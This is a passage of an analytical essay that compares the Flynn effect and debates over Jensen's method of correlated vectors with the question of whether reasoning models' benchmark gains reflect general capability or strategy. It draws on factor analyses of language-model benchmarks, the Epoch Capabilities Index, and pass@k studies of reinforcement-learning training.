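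The disagreement is easier to understand given that g is whatever the tests in a battery have in common. Vocabulary therefore has a high loading in a battery with many verbal tests, as matrices do in one with many abstract puzzles. Fluid scores rose about twice as fast as crystallized scores during the twentieth century, so the sign of the correlation depends heavily on which of the two kinds of test has the higher loadings. In one very broad collection of tests, a modified version of Raven's had a loading of 0.67, against 0.81 or 0.82 for three vocabulary tests, although Raven's, on which gains were largest, is reputed to be one of the best measures of g. The correlation of −0.38 therefore depends partly on which batteries went into the meta-analysis.

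Loadings can also change while scores rise. In the American samples that set the norms for the Wechsler children's scale, Juan-Espinosa and colleagues found that g accounted for 45.7% of the variation in scores in 1974 and 43.3% in 1991. The drop is small, but it is in the same direction as the more recent weakening of the general factor in German-speaking samples.

### Gains from taking a test again

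Retesting is a useful check on the method, because hardly anyone thinks that scoring higher the second time reflects a rise in general ability. If the method works, retest gains should not show a Jensen effect.

Comparing score gains with g loadings gives the expected result for gains from practice. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier studied these gains in *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007) and concluded that they are not gains in g. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) note in *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ* that the gains are significantly larger on the subtests with the lowest g loadings. Scores also depend less on g after practice, so a test can be a good measure of general ability at the first sitting and a worse one at the second.

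This is the closest human parallel to coached performance, and the Flynn effect resembles it in both respects. Gains across generations also tend to be somewhat larger on tests with low g loadings, and several studies have found that the general factor weakened as scores rose. The resemblance suggests a common cause but doesn't establish one, because different processes can produce similar average results.

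### Tests that yield to learned rules

Armstrong and Woodley propose a common cause. They argue that people gain most on tests they can solve by applying the same few rules repeatedly, where a rule is a specific procedure or piece of information that reliably leads to the solution. Their main example is Raven's. In 1990, psychologists found that combinations of five rules are enough to solve its problems. One rule might be that a figure gains a line with each step along a row.

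On this account, a person taking Raven's for the first time has to work out what kind of rule might apply, which draws heavily on general ability. Once the rules are familiar, the person mostly tries them one after another while keeping track of intermediate results, which draws more on working memory and on what they learned from earlier problems. Armstrong and Woodley suggest that mass education gave whole populations something like the benefit of a retest, by teaching rules of thumb directly and by making people better at spotting rules. They also offer a more speculative explanation based on evolved responses to safer environments, but the model doesn't depend on it.

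To test the idea, they sorted 14 tests into four levels of rule dependence. Raven's was alone at the highest level, and the lowest included a task in which children draw a man. The tests' gains per decade ranged from about half an IQ point in arithmetic to 5.7 points on Raven's. The correlation between level and gain was 0.60, which is statistically significant for 14 tests.

The result depends largely on Raven's. The sample contains two versions of it, and without them the correlation across the remaining 12 tests falls to about 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. Since the large gains on Raven's were part of what the model was designed to explain, they are weak evidence for it. Other tests fit the model poorly. Scores on the Cattell Culture Fair Test, at the second-highest level, rose only 1.3 points per decade, while scores on Coding, a speed test at the lowest level, rose 3.2.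 One of the two versions of Raven's had its problems rearranged in a way that made the rules harder to apply, but scores on it rose almost as fast as on the standard version.

Armstrong and Woodley acknowledge that their ratings were subjective and recommend using several raters in future. Ideally, those raters would not know which tests had gained most. With that improvement, the approach would be a good one, because researchers could rate how far a learned procedure helps on each test and use the ratings to predict where strategy gains should appear. The method of correlated vectors offers only indirect evidence of a strategy gain, in the form of low loadings.

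### How the correlation misleads

The correlation is a poor guide to the size of a general rise, as two invented cases show. The first is the four-test example from the previous section, which has a large general rise and an extra gain on symbol copying. The second has the same tests and loadings, but the factor rises by only 0.1 standard deviations and greater familiarity with tests adds 0.5 to every score.

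| | Loading | Gain with a large general rise and practice at copying | Gain with a small general rise and familiarity with all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal analogies | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Number series | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Symbol copying | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of gains with loadings | | −0.44 | +1.00 |
| Share of the average gain due to the factor | | 77% | 12% |

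Judging by the correlations alone would reverse the conclusion in both cases. The correlation is −0.44 in the case where the general factor produced most of the gain and +1 in the case where it produced very little. A correlation measures how closely points lie to a sloping line, but not how steep the line is or whether it passes through zero. With only four tests, a single outlier can also reverse the correlation's sign. An invariance test would reject equal intercepts in both cases.

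So a correlation of −0.38 for the Flynn effect does not exclude a large rise in g, since the invented case with a large general rise gives an even more negative value. The evidence against a simple general rise is stronger than this correlation alone only because the invariance tests described earlier also count against one.

False positives also occur in real data. In their analysis of five intelligence tests, Wicherts and colleagues found correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 in two data sets where measurement invariance failed. Dolan and colleagues reanalyzed two data sets on ethnic groups that earlier researchers had taken as support for Jensen's hypothesis. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 in the Dutch data, and the correlation was 0.62 for Black and White South Africans. Measurement invariance failed in both data sets, so Dolan and colleagues concluded that they could not determine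 what part g played, if any.

Jensen had reported an average correlation of 0.63 over 149 tests and considered it strong enough to call his hypothesis an empirical fact. The failed cases show that correlations of this size are not enough. Invariance did hold in the American data that Dolan examined in earlier work, but several competing models fitted about equally well, so the role of g remained hard to establish even there. In 2001, Lubke, Dolan and Kelderman constructed artificial populations that violated Jensen's assumptions and found that his method was quite insensitive to the violations.

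The method can also err in the other direction. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee concluded in 2005 that a variable can be very strongly related to g and still show no correlation with the loadings. The blogger Dienekes (2005) quotes their conclusions in *method of correlated vectors*. The loadings also depend on which subtests are in the battery, so results can vary widely between batteries, as they did in the dispute between Rushton and Flynn.

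The method performs worst when applied to single questions. Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, constructed cases in which every question measured the same ability without bias, and groups differed only in that ability. The correlation should have been close to 1 each time, but it ranged from 0.05 to 0.97. He also compared one group's real answers to the 60 questions of a Raven's test with another group's answers to 60 items about anger and anxiety, or about personality. The method still reported Jensen effects, although the two groups had answered tests that measure different things.

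This happens because both lists depend on how hard a question is. If 98% of people answer a question correctly, it does little to separate strong from weak test takers, so it correlates weakly with the total score. It also leaves almost no room for one group to outscore another. A question that about half of people get right can correlate strongly with the total score and show a large gap between groups. The two lists therefore tend to rise and fall together, whatever the questions measure. Loadings estimated for AI benchmarks are likely to have a similar problem, since many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers and some scores are close to 0 or 100.

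Not every criticism of the method is correct. The psychologist Peter Schönemann used a theorem in 1989 to argue that the correlations are mathematical artifacts. In *Viewing Spearman's hypothesis from the perspective of multigroup PCA* (2001), Dolan and Lubke concluded that the theorem does not support this claim. Ashton and Lee acknowledge that the method can give the right answer, provided that the variable is related only to g and the battery is an unbiased selection of tests.

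The method is still useful for rejecting the claim that a gain came entirely from the general factor. If that were true, the correlation would be near +1, so a clearly lower value counts against the claim if the tests are reliable and their loadings differ widely. No value of the correlation establishes what share of the gain the factor explains, and the factor could explain most of it even when the correlation is low. Researchers who have only averages and loadings can do better by listing each test's gain next to the gain predicted from its loading, which makes a single exceptional test easy to see.

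### Whether the pattern reveals the cause

Supporters of the method have often used it to identify causes as well. Armstrong and Woodley note that heritability and the effects of inbreeding are larger on subtests with higher g loadings, while gains from retesting and adoption are larger on subtests with lower ones. From patterns like these, some researchers infer that a Jensen effect indicates a genetic cause and that its opposite indicates an environmental one.

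Flynn disputed the inference in 2019 with examples from basketball. Suppose coaching improves easy skills first, such as simple passes, until players can hardly get better at them. Better coaching then widens the gap between teams mainly in the hard skills. If the same pattern holds for test questions, better schooling would produce a Jensen effect without any genetic difference.

In *Do schooling gains yield anomalous Jensen effects?*, te Nijenhuis, van der Boor and colleagues (2019) agreed that the method would be worthless for diagnosis if genetic and environmental causes both produced Jensen effects in good-sized meta-analyses. They then pooled 12 results on gains from schooling, covering 60,993 people, and found an average correlation of 0.13 between g loadings and gains. They took this to show no Jensen effect, writing that "real data trump thought experiments". Flynn replied in *A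 final reply to te Nijenhuis et al. (2019)* that training is only one way two groups can come to differ, and that researchers have to diagnose the causes case by case.

Both sides are partly right, because they were defending different claims. An average of 0.13 is good evidence that schooling does not usually produce strong Jensen effects. But Flynn needed only to show that an environmental cause could produce one, and an average over 12 results can't exclude that. The average is also slightly positive, which fits poorly with the view that environmental gains correlate negatively with g loadings.

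What caused a gain and how general it is are separate questions. Better nutrition or schooling might raise general ability, and a gain confined to one kind of puzzle could have almost any cause.

### Gains outside the general factor

Jensen called the rise in IQ scores "hollow" because it did not follow the g loadings. Flynn thought this confused which abilities tend to go together in people at one time with which abilities are worth having. If a country taught all its children to read maps, their map-reading scores would rise and their vocabulary scores would not. The gain would have little to do with g, but it would still help people find their way.

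Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen (2014), in *The g beyond Spearman's g*, tested Jensen's standard by applying his method to differences that clearly matter, the gaps in subtest scores between healthy people and people with conditions that impair thinking. If these gaps also fail to follow the g loadings, then a weak relationship with g does not make a difference in scores trivial.

Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who defends the importance of g, disagreed with Flynn in Cato Unbound's *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (2007). She argued that all mental tests measure mostly g, whatever their content, which seems to be a problem for Flynn. On a test with a g loading of 0.8, g accounts for 64% of the variation in scores, and all other influences together have a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the scores. If the Dutch army's test had that loading and none of its 20-point gain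 came from g, the other influences must have risen by more than two of their own standard deviations.

Such a large shift is possible because the 64% describes differences among people of the same generation. A habit that almost nobody had in 1952 and almost everybody had in 1982 would explain hardly any of the variation among draftees in either year, but it could explain most of the difference between the two years. A test can therefore measure mostly g within each generation even if most of the change between generations comes from something else.

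Whether the gains mattered in life is harder to establish. Armstrong and Woodley cite several trends that accompanied the gains, including rising income per person, younger top players in chess, bridge and Go, and teachers' reports that pupils had become more practically able. They take these as signs that some abilities really improved. Chess is perhaps the best example, since success at it doesn't depend on familiarity with IQ tests. But much else changed during the twentieth century, including how people trained for such games, so these trends are weak evidence that the abilities behind higher test scores were responsible.

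## The case that reasoning gains are gains in general capability

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. One explanation is that a general capability underlies all these scores, and that inference-time reasoning raises it. Supporters of this view can point out that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. They can also point out that these models learn to break problems into parts, check results and go back when something is wrong. These habits seem useful for almost any intellectual task, so a model that has acquired them is more capable in the ordinary sense.

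### A common factor in benchmark scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of AI models' scores, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks mostly rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.56, but three factors described them better than one. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next word of a text).

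The three factors also correlated differently with the models' properties. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change which improves one ability may impair another. Their sample was small for so many tasks, and the comparative fit index was only 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.95. But a second statistical method gave much the same three factors.

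A much larger study found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They used twelve tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. The tests' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and the highest was for a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions.

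Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but that model gave no usable solution. They found their final model, which has one additional factor for knowledge and reading, by exploring the data, so its exact structure is less certain than the strength of the correlations.

Ilić and Gignac's results may differ from those of Burnell and colleagues partly because the tests were different. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came mainly from tasks that score how well a model predicts text, and none of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measure that. A battery of only questions with right answers is more likely to produce a single factor.

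The most recent of these analyses is in Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. It used scores that Artificial Analysis had collected for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, every loading was above 0.76, and the usual statistical check did not support adding a second factor.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

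Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, models released several years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The spread in release dates explains less of Ilić and Gignac's result, since half of their models had been on the leaderboard for under five months. But their models differed greatly in size, and larger ones tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54). The correlations themselves are well established, whatever such a factor means.

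### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI has turned this common ranking into a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for capability, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α (alpha). The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the curve used in item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise with capability. For example, Epoch AI puts two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, at the same difficulty of 145.4 but gives them slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

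The procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. This allows a 2022 model and a 2026 model to be placed on one scale, even though every benchmark that was hard in 2022 has become too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad capability rather than particular skills. By mid-2026, the index drew on 41 benchmarks.

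The index cannot show that there is only one capability, because its formula gives each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), write that a single number "of course" doesn't fully capture what models can do. They chose it for simplicity, then checked how well it predicted actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

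Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

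This second component was only just distinguishable from noise, but Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence that developers improve different abilities separately instead of improving one ability that underlies them all. The component does not seem to separate reasoning models from others. Its five lowest scorers are GPT-5 and o4-mini, which reason at length, and three versions of GPT-4o, which do not. If reasoning gave models a very distinctive profile, a component might have reflected it, so this result slightly favors the general view. It is only weak evidence, because the analysis combined all the thinking levels of a model and kept only the best score on each benchmark.

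### Faster progress since 2024

Supporters of the general view can also point out that the index began to rise faster. Epoch AI analyzed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and tracked the best score to date. The best fit was a line with one bend, rising by 8.3 points a year at first and by 15.5 afterwards. The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

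The time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also began growing faster. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Epoch AI dates a 40% speed-up in its growth to October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model.

The timing on the index itself fits less well. Epoch AI's best estimate for the bend is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released on 12 September. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before the release.

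The early date is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because the fitted line had to be continuous. Suppose an index climbs 8 points a year, jumps 5 points in September when a new kind of model appears, and then climbs 14 points a year. A line that can bend but not jump fits best if it turns upward several months before September, since it has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. Something like this may have happened, since the best result in the scores published with the analysis went from 132 in May 2024 to 136 for o1-mini in September and 142 for o1 in December.

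Part of the acceleration seems to have come before reasoning models, however. The best score hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.6). It then rose by almost six points by the end of May, when no reasoning model was public. Individual models' scores are uncertain by several points or more, so none of these steps is strong evidence on its own. But the trend before the bend is slow in large part because nothing clearly beat GPT-4 for eleven months, and that period ended before any reasoning model was public.

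The method is also open to some doubt. Ho and colleagues tested a similar procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compared how well they predicted later data. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. These lines show a jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A later estimate puts growth in the index at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Bogaart,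 Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index, above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

Together, these results make it likely that reasoning models brought faster progress on the index, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning at inference time. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written chains of thought within the same few months. The comparison is also between generations of models, which differ in many other ways.

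Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which is an important caveat for the general view. Developers have worked hard to improve models in these fields, and programs can check the answers, which makes the problems easy to use in reinforcement learning. Progress may not have accelerated as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

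Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate; a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML also tests programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In the component analysis, WeirdML had a weight of 0.26 on the general component, almost the same as the 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. If the general component had simply begun to rise faster, progress on WeirdML should have sped up as well. The evidence is thin, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, but anyone who holds the general view still has to explain the result.

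### Why reasoning skills might be general

Trends and correlations don't explain how reasoning could raise a general capability. The usual answer is that reasoning training teaches habits useful on many kinds of tasks.

Checking is the simplest example. If a model gets each step of a problem right 95% of the time, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it learns to notice and correct half of its mistakes, each step comes out right 97.5% of the time, and the chance of getting all twenty right rises to 60%. Checking should also help with a proof, a computer program or a legal argument, because in each an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

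Breaking a problem into parts helps in a similar way. A model that cannot answer a hard question directly may be able to answer each of the easier questions that make it up. Backtracking, or abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point, lets the model recover from a bad start. Without it, a model that chooses the wrong method at the beginning has little chance of solving the problem, however well it does the later steps.

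Ilić and Gignac use part of this argument to explain why mathematics had the highest loading in their study. Language models tend to carry mistakes forward through multi-step problems. A model that is better at correcting them should do better at mathematics and at a wide range of other tasks, which would raise its general factor. They proposed this explanation but did not test it. Later reasoning training did produce such behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which increasingly checked its own steps.

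On this view, gains from reasoning are gains in capability even if reasoning is only a set of habits. An engineer who plans her work and checks her calculations is a better engineer than one who doesn't, and nobody subtracts the benefit of these habits when judging her ability. If a habit improves performance on nearly everything, there is little practical difference between having it and being more capable.

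This argument is strong if the habits help with nearly everything, but the arithmetic above suggests that they help very unevenly. Catching half of its mistakes raises the model's success rate by 24 percentage points on a twenty-step problem, but by only 2.5 points on a one-step question. The gain thus depends on the number of steps in a task, which need not match the task's loading on the general factor. The two could be correlated, since mathematics has both many steps and high loadings. But a test of obscure facts may also have a high loading, and checking does little for recall.

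More reasoning can also make performance worse. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices that used letters and symbols instead of shapes. When there were eight answers to choose from, four models did better on average with reasoning off. When models had to write the answer themselves or work from images, turning reasoning off had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that long chains of thought make a model more likely to be misled by the wrong options. Part of the result may also be due to two of the models sometimes reasoning for so long that they ran out of space for an answer.

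Four models is a small sample, and a model that learned when to stop might avoid the problem. But Raven's is known as a measure of g, so failure on it counts against the idea that the skill is general-purpose.

### From a strong factor to a general gain

The weakest part of the case is the inference that a later gain must be an increase in general capability. Even if one general factor explains most of the differences among models at one time, that doesn't show that a later gain is an increase in that factor. IQ tests measured mostly g within each generation, yet much of the rise in scores between generations seems to have come from something else.

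The same could happen with AI models. Ilić and Gignac collected their data in March 2024, before the first public reasoning models, so differences in how long models reasoned can have contributed little to the variation among them. Their general factor reflects the differences that were present, including size. A new technique could raise scores in a different way, and we could not predict this from a factor estimated beforehand.

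The Epoch Capabilities Index has a related problem, because it turns any gain into a gain in general capability. For example, a model with an index of 140 scores 50% on each of ten benchmarks that all have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Suppose reasoning raises its scores on five benchmarks in mathematics and coding to 88%, the score expected from a model at 160, and leaves the other five at 50%. A least-squares fit raises the model's index by eight points, to 148, which implies a score of 69% on every benchmark, although its actual score on each is either 50% or 88%.

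The size of the rise also depends on the mix of benchmarks. If seven of the ten were in mathematics and coding, the same model would reach 152. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. A faster rise in the index could therefore reflect either a broad improvement or a large improvement on the kinds of task most common in the index. Errors in the predicted scores can help distinguish the two, as can Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which show when a model is stronger in one field than expected from its general score.

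Supporters of the general view can reasonably reply by citing the 2026 analysis. Artificial Analysis scores many models with reasoning on and off, so the 156 models presumably include both kinds. If reasoning produced a different pattern of strengths, a second factor might have appeared, and none did. This is probably the best evidence for their inference, but any technique that raises scores on all ten benchmarks, even by different amounts, will tend to put the models that use it ahead on all of them. That makes the benchmarks correlate more strongly and so strengthens the first factor, whatever the source of the gain.

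The loadings from that analysis all lie between 0.76 and 1, which at least allows a definite prediction from the general view. If reasoning works only by raising the general factor, the benchmark that gains least should still gain about three quarters as much, in standard deviations, as the one that gains most. Testing this requires scores from the same models at different thinking levels, on tasks that vary in how much written working can help.

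## The case that reasoning gains are gains in strategy

If reasoning improves a model's strategy and not its general capability, the gains should vary across tasks by more than the loadings predict. People who hold this view usually give one of three explanations: the model already has the ability and reasoning training only draws it out; a chain of thought gives the model extra time; or developers train models on the kinds of task found in benchmarks, so scores rise faster than general ability.

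Each explanation makes a different prediction. If training only draws out ability the model already has, an untrained model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. If reasoning helps only by giving a model more time, a trained model's advantage should disappear once an untrained one works for just as long. If training targets benchmarks, gains should be small on other kinds of task, however long the model works. All three could be true of the same model, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

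### Many attempts at the same problem

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes reasoning training as a way of drawing out ability, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most later methods are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces.

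To test the idea, researchers compare a trained model with its base model, meaning the model as it was before reasoning training, and give both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will nearly always fail at a single attempt, but its pass@128 is 92%.

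Suppose a test consists of an easy problem and a hard one. The base model solves the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers it on the hard one to zero. The average scores are then:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The same training would nearly triple the score on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but would look like a large loss of ability on one that allows 128.

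*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

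A base model could solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that its reasoning-trained version solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Reasoning training also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind the base model.

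Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Pass@k can therefore detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the lack of such an increase after reinforcement learning more informative.

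### Lucky guesses and hidden gains

More attempts also mean more chances of a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested for such guesses by cutting a chain of thought at various points, letting the model finish it 128 times from each point, and counting how often it reached the right answer. The success rate should rise as the model completes the important steps of a real solution, whereas in a guess it stays near zero until the very end. On AIME 2024, this late jump appeared in 20% of the correct solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 14% of those from the 7-billion-parameter version. On AIME 2025, discounting such answers lowered both models' pass@k substantially.

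Yue and colleagues tested models from the same family, so guessing probably inflated some of their mathematics figures, but it doesn't explain the whole result. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. Their programming results showed the same pattern, even though a guessed program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

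A model's average score can also fall while it learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that the model became able to solve some that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts. It lost the ability to solve a larger number, so overall pass@256 fell. When the researchers restricted training updates to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

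This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning training never extends a model's range. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model lacked the ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, though very rarely.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Training leaves most of what the base model has learned unchanged, so the model improves mainly on easy problems. It can also learn to solve hard problems, but it then forgets how to solve some easy ones. In fields where the model has trained heavily, this forgetting hides the improvement. On unfamiliar tasks, the model forgets little, and pass@k can rise.

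### Longer training and outside help

The formula for reasoning training helps explain why a model so rarely learns to solve problems that were beyond it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the questions it would have to learn from to extend its range.

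To remedy this, they began each round of training by showing the model structured solutions to twenty problems near the limit of what it could solve, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models' level across five models, whereas ordinary reasoning training lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions contained information that the models had not found for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

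A small amount of such information can be enough. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought, and as little as 20% of it let them solve problems they had failed. Evidently they could do much of the remaining work once they had the right start.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to test this. It trains a model for more steps on a wider variety of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, ProRL kept expanding the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, but progress leveled off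 on others.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, describes a test that led a team to cancel a planned longer training run. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had missed. The sample was small, though, and the team did not try ProRL's method.

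Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model was likely to give but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of activity, whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end. It interprets them as new reasoning behaviors. Both findings could be correct, since a model might acquire new habits without changing how it represents arithmetic errors. The number of new features doesn't show how many more problems the model can solve.

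### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026, much of the remaining disagreement is about training conditions. Ordinary reasoning training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The range of problems it can solve seems to grow when training concentrates on hard problems, lasts longer on varied tasks or includes outside help. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning helps create capabilities only when combined with something that changes what a model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information.

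Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Much larger models with far more training may behave differently.

Part of the dispute is about what "already has the ability" means. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Whether an ability was already present therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step problem right half the time will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but hardly anyone would have said before training that the model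 could solve the problem.

Even if training only draws out ability a model already has, the gain could still be general, as long as training made the model more reliable on every kind of task in proportion to the task's loading on the general factor. The pass@k results support the strategy view only to the extent of showing that a large benchmark gain can come mostly from choosing better among solutions the model could already produce.

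### What models can do without written reasoning

Pass@k comparisons don't separate ability from written reasoning, because both the base model and the trained model can write out their working. Testing what a model can do without a chain of thought is more direct.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity, led to models that reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the models' architecture also helped. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the blogger draganover, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning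 without writing.

These findings fit the idea that pretraining supplies the ability and written reasoning is a way of using it. They don't establish that idea, because better pretraining presumably helps written reasoning too, and reasoning training might improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

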